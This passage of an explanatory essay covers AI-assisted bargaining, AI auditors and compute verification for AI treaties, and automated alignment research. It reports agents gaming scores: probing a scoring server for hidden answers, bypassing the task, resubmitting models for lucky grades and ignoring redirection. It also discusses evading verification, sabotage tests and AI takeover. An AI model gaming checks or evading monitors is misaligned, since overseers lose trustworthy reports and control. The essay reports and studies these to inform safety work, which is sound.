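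The seller can reason the same way. In the standard solution to this game, a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. Neither can do better by changing strategy if the other doesn't.

| Buyer's value | Seller's value | Buyer's offer | Seller's ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.45 | Trade at about 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 | No trade, though both could have gained |
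| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.65 | No trade, and nothing lost |

The offer meets or exceeds the ask only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in this case no other rules meeting their conditions do better on average.

The loss is easy to calculate. Write *d* for the difference *v* − *c*. Its probability density is 1 − *d* for differences between 0 and 1, so the average gain if every worthwhile trade happened would be

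∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 0 to 1 = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

If trades happen only when the difference is at least 1/4, the same integral runs from 1/4 to 1 and equals 9/64. Dividing 9/64 by 1/6 gives 27/32, or about 84%.

The missing 16% comes from many failed deals that would each have produced only a small gain. A worthwhile trade exists half the time but takes place only 9/32 of the time, so about 44% of worthwhile deals fail.

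This is consistent with the high rates of agreement in the experiments. The 84% figure applies only to this spread of values. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, only the buyer had private information, and Bergemann and colleagues' agents did not necessarily play the best possible strategies.

AI can still remove other obstacles to agreement. It can read thousands of pages, compare far more possible deals than a human team could, and respond at any hour. But a faster mediator does not give the parties more reason to be honest. An AI that negotiates for one party may make the problem worse, since serving that party well includes understating what it would pay.

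### Ways around the theorem

Forethought accepts that lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit a party, but hopes to make such cases rare, unprofitable or hard to recognise. One way is through repeated dealings. If two parties expect to trade a hundred times, a buyer who always claims to value things at almost nothing will lose credibility. The mediator could also limit the buyer to about fifty claims below 0.5, since about that many honest reports should fall there. This would require many separate deals of similar importance, whereas a treaty may be a single decision. Reputation works similarly across different partners, but only if they can eventually learn who exaggerated, and they may never learn a party's true limit.

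Adding issues can help for a different reason. The theorem applies only when there is doubt about whether any deal is worthwhile. If the buyer's value were always between 1 and 2 and the seller's between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 1 would always suit both. Negotiators who add port fees to a dispute over fish may find a package that both sides clearly prefer to no deal. AI should be good at finding such packages, although each side could still misreport which one it prefers.

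An outside sponsor could also subsidize the trade to remove the incentive to lie. The buyer would pay the seller's reported value, the seller would receive the buyer's reported value, and the sponsor would cover the difference. Neither side's report would affect its own price, so neither would gain by lying. In the standard case, the sponsor would pay 1/6 on average, as much as the trade is worth to the two sides. That might be worthwhile for an agreement that also protects billions of bystanders, though not for a sale of used furniture. The sponsor would have to make sure that the two sides were not colluding to increase the subsidy.

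The theorem also assumes that people can work out the best lie, which they often cannot. If the rules are complicated enough, honesty may be a human negotiator's safest choice in practice. Capable AI delegates could make this less likely by searching for lies that benefit their users. Designers would therefore have to test a mediator against the strongest available delegates and repeat the tests as models improve.

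### Agreements between AI companies or nuclear states

Forethought thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to very powerful AI, because competition otherwise pushes developers to race. It also warns that the same tools could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup. The experiments so far offer only limited guidance on such high-stakes agreements between rivals.

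Participants in the Habermas Machine trials gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas two AI companies agreeing to a joint pause would each give up money and perhaps a lead. Each would know privately how close it was to its next breakthrough, and might exaggerate how much it would lose by waiting to get concessions from the other. They would also need precise terms. On Habermolt, the statements that best represented the agents' views tended to be vague, while specific statements lost support. A vague text may be good enough for a citizens' group, but in an arms agreement it could let both sides claim they were complying.

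Simulated markets come closer to negotiations between states because the agents have opposing interests, but most involve a single sale with clear payoffs and a guarantee that both sides will keep the bargain. States have no such guarantee, so they need ways to check compliance. A mid-range model that accepts a losing contract 0.6% of the time might be acceptable for buying office supplies, but not for negotiating over nuclear weapons. Officials would therefore have to approve the final terms, which brings back some of the delay that delegates were meant to remove.

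Simulations can also make agreement look too easy. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the starting answers of real people in 100 groups and had the agents discuss the same logic problem. Even after corrections for measurement differences, full agreement was 34 to 44 percentage points more common among the AI groups than the human ones. A ministry that rehearsed a negotiation this way could badly overestimate its chances of reaching a deal.

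The theorem is less discouraging for the largest dangers, because it mainly applies to deals whose total benefit is small compared with each side's uncertainty about the other. If two nuclear states would both gain enormously from avoiding an accidental war, exaggeration need not prevent a deal on a hotline or on warning each other of missile tests. Exaggeration is a greater obstacle when the balance is close, as with a pause that one AI company believes would hurt it almost as much as the added safety would help it.

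A lack of trust may limit the use of these systems before the theorem does. Project Deal gives a state good reason to worry that a rival's stronger model would take advantage of its own weaker one, and that its officials would not notice. An AI company's competitors would find it equally hard to accept a mediator built on that company's model.

The evidence is more encouraging for using AI within one side of a negotiation. Córdova and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission's finding that American agencies each held clues to the attacks but shared too little to piece them together. A government's ministries may likewise hold scattered information when they prepare for arms talks. Because they share an interest in a good result, they resemble the groups in the hiring experiment more than rival states do. They could use an AI facilitator without waiting for the other side to trust it, provided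 it ran on a system secure enough for their secrets.

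## AI systems that verify agreements

Two rival states might refuse to sign a limit on AI training even if both preferred it to an open race. Each would want to inspect the other's data centres, because a state that secretly ignored the limit could gain a lead. But an inspector with full access could also steal the models, training methods and customer data inside, so the states would have to either risk exposing their secrets or trust each other to comply.

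Forethought suggests that AI systems could act as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak what they learn. The parties can delete an AI inspector's memory, which they can't do with a human inspector.

### A confidential auditor

Forethought's design is for an organisation that wants to prove something to another without opening its files. Suppose company A has promised its rival, company B, not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The audit would work as follows:

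1. A and B agree on an AI auditor and on the exact questions it will answer, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit.
2. The auditor reads A's private data, including records of what its chips did, and asks for anything important that seems to be missing.
3. It forms hypotheses, for example that A disguised one large run as several small ones, and looks for evidence for and against each.
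4. It writes a report that answers the agreed questions and reveals nothing else about A's work. The report also covers how good the auditor's access was and whether anyone seemed to be misleading it.
5. Both companies receive the report, and the operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

The comment on access matters because "no violation found" means little if the auditor saw only half the records. Forethought considers verification systems one of its harder proposals, since the most useful versions would need to be extremely reliable. It guesses that early uses might include showing investors that a company is financially sound without giving them its detailed accounts.

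*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a basic prototype of an AI auditor, built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine. The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a processor that hides data from the computer's owner and can prove which code it is running. Both parties sign a plan containing the exact code and prompts, and neither can change it alone. The plan can restrict the output to yes or no. With one such answer a week, the auditor could reveal at most 52 bits a year, equivalent to six or seven characters of text, even if it misbehaved completely.

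### What each side has to trust

Company B needs a model that A cannot easily fool. If the model is open, A can study its own copy in private to find out what misleads it. A secret model would be harder to prepare for, but A would have to accept a model it could not examine. A commenter on the prototype suggests using five models from five countries and releasing only what at least three of them agree on. No single company could then bias the result or leak secrets unless two others cooperated. This largely addresses the concern that both sides would depend on one company's model. The vote should also reduce accidental mistakes. If each model wrongly cleared a violator 10% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would do so only about 0.9% of the time. Models trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

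Both sides also have to trust the prompt. A question about "training a model" may leave it unclear whether further training of an old model counts, so they need to test the wording on many examples before signing. If the auditor flags something innocent, the prototype lets the accused party supply more context, which the auditor assesses under another agreed prompt. This makes false alarms easier to correct, so the parties can set the auditor to flag possible violations more readily. Appeals don't catch missed violations, though, because a party that the auditor wrongly clears has no reason to appeal.

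Researchers have also found ways to attack trusted execution environments, and the audit is only as secure as the chip it runs on. Two companies might both be happy to use Amazon's computers, but the United States and China would probably want much stronger assurance.

The hardest thing to establish is that the data are complete, because A could hand over accurate records from nine data centres and never mention a tenth. The same commenter would prefer the auditor to query the data centre directly rather than rely on what A submits. The prototype's developers propose that a human evaluator with broad access return regularly to check that the auditor is still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions to ask. They point out that METR has already placed an evaluator inside Anthropic. This suggests that an AI auditor could save human inspectors a lot of work but not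 replace them.

### Structured transparency in practice

The auditor is an example of *structured transparency*, which means revealing an agreed fact about private data without revealing the data. Another example is Anthropic Insights, originally called Clio, which Anthropic already uses to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading their conversations.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to analyze users' conversations while protecting their privacy. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers and discards any group with too few users or conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the summaries and group sizes. Processing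 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test the system, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated spam accounts, whose pattern nobody could have seen in any single conversation.

The system can produce quite precise results. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting, and that about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Outside researchers first used the system in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each investigated their own questions using about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that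 people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

The 94% figure probably overstates how well the system does on such questions. Its answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because a badly phrased prompt had probably made them misleading. It also warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. An auditor looking for treaty violations could easily make the same mistake.

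Privacy is also uncertain. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the summaries from 5,000 conversations. In 2026 a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries that Anthropic planned to publish. It failed, but linked one group to a particular open-source project. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that recovered the medical history from up to 65% of artificial target conversations in a local copy of the system. Annamalai and colleagues do not think the Imperial audit rules out such an attack, which Anthropic considers possible but impractical.

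Clio's protections come with no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative based on *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's data can affect the output. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

probability of any result with your data ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without it.

If ε is 0.1, including your conversation can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer learns very little about you. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more random noise, which makes the results less accurate.

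Outside researchers also had to trust Anthropic, which drew the samples, ran the system on its own servers and decided which summaries to share. Anthropic altered or withheld less than 5% of the summaries in each study and gave its reasons. Researchers may accept that arrangement, but a rival state would want evidence outside the operator's control.

### How to check what a data centre is doing

Proposals for verifying limits on AI development focus on specialised AI chips, which are easier to count and inspect than data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of these chips for months. A verifier would need to confirm that the operator did the work it reported, that the resulting models comply with the rules, that known data centres did no unreported work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.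 A cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected. For example, if the first three checks each caught 95% of violations but a hidden data centre had only a 40% chance of discovery, the cheat would build the hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | How it would help | Main difficulty |
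|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | States may not trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices check data passing between chips against the reported work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether the reported work accounts for all the computing | Checking the reports probably requires separate, trusted computers |
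| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the other side's help | Third parties may be unable to check the evidence |

The last three need little new technology, so states could start on them quickly. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress. However, some of the raw data already exist. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies record which chips customers use, for how many hours, and how much power and network capacity they consume.

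*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a working draft on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It describes how network taps could protect secrets. A tap copies the traffic in a data centre and calculates a *hash* of each piece, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to computers in an isolated room. Those computers check the data against the rules and release only an agreed result. Even random samples could amount to millions of pieces of work a day, too many for people to read, so an AI auditor would be well suited to checking them.

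Random checks can catch fairly small violations. If 0.1% of the records contain forbidden work, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the checks can only find what passed through a tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a similar device, leaves to others the problems of finding undeclared computers and deciding whether the declared work obeys the rules.

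Sensors have produced the most concrete results so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warned in April 2026 that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Much finer measurements seem to do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. Their system used five-second recordings to identify whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI, and it was 97% accurate on AI models that were new to it. Attempts to disguise training lowered the detection rate in some tests.

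*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the same type of chip, comparing its current with earlier recordings of permitted work. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would therefore have to look for alarms from many chips at once, which should occur when thousands of them train one large model. Nobody has tested this, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. The method can also fail without warning if the operator tampers with the original recordings.

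### How long it would take

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, but not rules about the computing that happens inside data centres. They think verifying such rules would become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Verification devices outside the chips might take only months to design, build and install. New security features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the world's stock of chips. The parties would also need to build and guard a neutral data centre together to run checks on secret data.

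The working draft is more ambitious and aims for a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, using existing parts, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet built one. Interest is growing, and more than 100 researchers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) on verifying AI development, but experiments on single chips are still far from a working treaty system.

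States in a hurry could use cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. As a last resort, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), states could switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. A complete halt at known sites is therefore the easiest limit to verify, but it would also end all the useful work the chips were doing. Better technology would mainly help by letting states ban dangerous training while allowing everything else to continue.

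### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Like AI chips, this material has many legitimate uses, so inspectors have to check what a state does with it. The state declares what it has, and the agency checks that the declaration is accurate and complete. Accuracy alone is not enough. In the 1980s, Iraq worked secretly on a bomb while inspectors regularly checked its declared material.

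An inspector can weigh uranium when she arrives, but an AI computation may leave no trace unless something recorded it at the time, so occasional visits would miss a lot. The IAEA has also had decades to improve its methods, whereas AI verification has received serious attention only since about 2023.

Verifiers also need to decide what to do about suspicious results. A mismatched hash could be evidence of cheating, or a particle from space might have flipped a bit in a computer's memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let parties cheat. The working draft proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would end in a clear explanation. A useful rule from nuclear inspections is that other states can presume a country that refuses to cooperate is hiding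 a violation.

The IAEA mostly leaves enforcement to states, and they may not act effectively. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declaration did not match the evidence, but other governments failed to stop the country's nuclear programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI auditor would be just as unable to stop a state that was willing to accept the consequences of being caught.

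Harack and colleagues agree that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will, but they point out that better verification can make agreement more attractive, as it did before the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. An accident or a frightening experiment could, within weeks, make leaders much more willing to negotiate about AI. They would then have to rely on whatever verification tools people had already built and tested.

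## AI agents that do alignment research

A verified limit on AI training would allow more time for alignment research, and AI agents could do some of that research. An *automated alignment researcher* is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments on alignment. These agents have beaten human researchers on some narrow problems where a computer can score every attempt. There is much less evidence that they can help on problems where human judgement is the only check, and a convincing wrong answer to one of those problems could be worse than no answer.

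### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the general case for using AI to improve AI safety in a March 2025 essay. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build even more capable ones. In the other, people use AI systems they can safely control to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable systems to improve it further. If AI speeds up the first loop while safety still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, Carlsmith expects developers to quickly end up with systems they cannot control, unless they hold back a great deal.

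Carlsmith's safety loop includes alignment, judging how dangerous a system is, and slowing development when necessary, so forecasting systems, AI negotiators and inspection tools all belong to it. He considers automated alignment research the most important part. The safety loop can either outpace the capability loop or restrain it, but restraint limits safety researchers to the current generation of AI.

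Carlsmith would most like developers to spend time in a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but could not overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. A pause before that point mainly gives human researchers more time, while a pause within it also gives more time to very capable AI systems that do research. He calls the next stage the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people rely on them not to want to. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, would widen the sweet spot.

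He admits that there may be no sweet spot, because AI that can help enough may already be able to take over. Even if there is one, developers might pass through it too fast to benefit, or fail to get the systems to do their best safety work. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to develop AI quickly and slow down only at the last moment. Restraint may be a skill that developers and governments need to practise early.

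Some critics think the safety loop doesn't exist. One argues that advances in AI capability obviously lead to further advances but don't lead to safety in any comparable way, so each advance probably widens the gap and only a halt would give safety an edge. A defender of the loop replied with a rough estimate. Suppose well-aligned AI systems could do as much research in a year as 3 million top human experts, and a company spent a fifth of that effort on alignment. In two months, they would do 100,000 years of expert work on alignment, or about as much as 10,000 experts would do in a decade. The critic answered that this assumes the hardest part is solved, since the AI systems would already have to be trying their best at work that nobody can easily check.

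Others accept that AI could help eventually, but think people must make the main breakthrough first. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who in 2024 said plans like his make an "ordering error", arguing that people need aligned AI before they can safely use it to solve alignment. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further and thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting the technical problem.

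Carlsmith replies, in a second essay from April 2025, that developers do not have to align a superintelligence straight away. They could first build a system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence alone, they could also build the research system first and then have much more help with the rest. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the automated route is at least as promising as the human one, and both could fail. One commenter also pointed out that the world's safety depends on every leading developer, so it may not help much if one careful company stays in the sweet spot while a rival moves past it.

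### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic tested automated researchers on *weak-to-strong supervision*, a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model takes the human's role and labels training examples, making many mistakes. A larger model then learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to do better than the smaller one, and ideally as well as it would have done with correct labels.

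Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "student" is the larger model's score after it learns from the weak labels, "weak" is the teacher's own score, and "ceiling" is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, the main results would look like this:

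| | PGR | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| No better than the teacher | 0 | 60 |
| Best result by human researchers | 0.23 | 64.6 |
| Best result by the agents | 0.97 | 79.4 |
| As good as training on correct labels | 1 | 80 |

Two of the researchers got the human result by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could write code, train models and send predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

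Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them. That alone scored 0.68, almost three times the human result. Another kept only the examples whose labels fitted how the larger model already grouped similar texts, and scored 0.75. The agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

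The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. Otherwise, they settled on the same few ideas. Strict instructions made them perform worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments, whereas agents left to themselves ran quick, small tests first.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates how good the methods are, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and adapt to the test. Their results on new tasks are more informative. The agents developed their methods by predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to judging mathematical answers, but only 0.47 on judging computer code, still double the human baseline. The second method they tried scored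 0.75 on mathematics and reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 seems not to have been tested at that scale. The researchers suspect that their way of drawing out what Sonnet 4 already knew was too crude. The April experiment therefore demonstrated an improvement only in small models, though a single failed attempt doesn't prove that the agents' ideas are useless for large ones.

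The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score went up.

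The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents chose their submissions more carefully but used the same tricks. The researchers chose this problem because it was easy to score, and they watched closely, so people should expect at least as much gaming elsewhere.

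### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical job. They chose ten common faults in AI models, including deception, making up facts, and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users instead of sticking to the truth. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to train it out of a small open-weight model. The process worked as follows:

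1. Four other agents surveyed published research and wrote up the methods that might help.
2. Each researcher agent read the survey and its colleagues' results, chose an idea, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code. It rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used questions from the tests.
4. The agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.
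5. A separate program scored the new model, checked that it had not lost too much general ability, and posted the score for all the agents to see.

The researchers measured what share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed on each of three to five public tests. They combined these results into one score using a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, a method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests would average 63% but score 43%. If it made no progress on one test, its score would be zero.

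According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on another test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. They also mostly persisted when tested with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke misbehaviour in another. Since nobody used Petri to choose the winning methods, this is fairly good evidence that the models had changed their behaviour and had not just learned to pass particular tests. Agents that worked on only one test did not find methods that generalised.

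For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. These ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid the humans $150 an hour.

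The humans were at a disadvantage because they could not test an idea, see its score and improve it, which is how most research succeeds, though they had up to eight hours to develop it. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. A second attempt might easily have changed that, since an idea that made progress on all but one test still scored zero.

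The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. If 150 methods each truly closed 50% of the gap, and random error typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would be around 58%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods.

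Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. This comparison needs care because the human figure is the average of six people's ideas, while the agents' is the average of their best methods from several runs. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. The 30 runs that began with one did about as well as another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the human literature, though, and they mostly improved on methods they found there. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. So the experiment shows that agents can search very efficiently among variations of known ideas. It is weaker evidence about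 whether they could find a new approach if the known ones stopped working.

The training may also have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. An appendix to the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that scores for this skill fell under all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of the ten faults. These methods passed because the check rejected only falls too large to be explained by chance, which meant roughly 11 to 13 points with so few test questions. A company would want a much more sensitive check before using any of these methods in a product.

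Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and no cheating attempt became a winning method. The true number could be higher, because the system that checked for cheating ran on the same model as the agents and might have shared their blind spots. The researchers also relied on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

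A final test came closer to Carlsmith's safety loop, in which today's AI helps to align its successor. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

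This is much more encouraging than the null result in April, but the agent was working directly towards the score the researchers used to compare the two versions. Anthropic's full training has to address many problems outside the ten categories. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually go through.

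### When human judgement is the only check

Both experiments used problems on which a computer could grade each attempt in minutes or hours. Grading matters, Carlsmith explains in his second essay, because if developers can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI system on that signal, or at least keep changing the system until its work improves. If they can't tell the difference, the system may learn to produce work that looks good to them.

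Carlsmith divides research into three types. In "number go up" research, a single score measures progress, as in the two experiments. In what he calls normal science, there may be no single score, but researchers can test an idea by making predictions and running more experiments. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, as when they try to decide, before a superintelligence exists, whether a plan for controlling it would work. He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a poor one of judging conceptual research, where experts can disagree for decades.

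Even so, he is fairly optimistic, because he thinks much of alignment research is normal science. Automated researchers could do a huge amount of it, including experiments on how to check other AI systems' work. For example, they could test whether people judge a hard argument more accurately after hearing two AI systems debate it. They could also develop better ways to read a model's internal workings. People could then use the best of these methods to check AI's conceptual research. The plan depends on the methods still working for questions with no known answer, and on people having enough time to go through the stages in order.

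Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried. They call a task *crisp* if it has clear standards of success and *fuzzy* if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't say exactly how they know. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which people make systematic errors, because training an AI on their judgement would teach it the same errors.

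Alignment research can't avoid such tasks. Developers can't put a powerful AI system in a position to cause a catastrophe to see whether it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty. They then have to decide how much the results show about how the system would behave when the stakes are real. Even the August study leaves this decision to people. A computer can score a model on a test of deception, but a person has to judge whether a better score means the model has become more honest.

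Bowkis and colleagues argue that these judgements could go badly wrong even if the agents have no wish to deceive anyone. People reward agents for research that seems right, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. And they can produce far more work than anyone can read carefully.

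Developers can also misjudge a model's safety when they combine many results that rely on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new model is safe, but each would miss a dangerous model half the time. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten would miss it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the danger, the chance rises to about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to share such an assumption, and nobody may notice.

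In other sciences, researchers can correct errors of judgement when later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether until experiments proved them wrong. Developers who wrongly conclude that a very powerful AI system is safe may not get the chance to correct themselves. This argument is strongest for systems that could take over. With today's models, developers can still release a model, discover a fault and fix it, so the two experiments are useful practice.

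Deliberate sabotage would make all this harder. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports no spontaneous sabotage by several recent models, although the models could usually tell the tests from real use.

The choice of score can cause trouble even when the agents aren't sabotaging the research. In a series of runs in 2026, researchers asked a team of agents to gather evidence and write an essay, and an AI judge graded each version. The agents soon found that the judge's grades varied at random. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it almost unaltered to get a lucky grade. When the researchers asked them to do good research instead, the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

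Another run in the series went unexpectedly well. Its agents reached the highest possible score almost at once and, since they could not raise it further, invented harder tests and used them to improve their work. The researchers saw similar behaviour when they repeated the run. They also found that the agents' descriptions of their own work became harder to understand as a run went on. A few runs can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a score can distract agents from its purpose, and that people may struggle to check the results even when the agents do useful work.

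Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train agents on questions that people can grade and hope the skill carries over to questions they can't, or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people make more reliably. Neither solves the problem yet, because nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to questions without known answers, and the smaller judgements may share hidden assumptions. One practical way to study this is to take problems that experts can grade but other people can't, and see which methods help the non-experts reach the right verdict.

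### The pace of capabilities research

Whether automated alignment research is fast enough depends on how much AI is speeding up the rest of AI research. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen people. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

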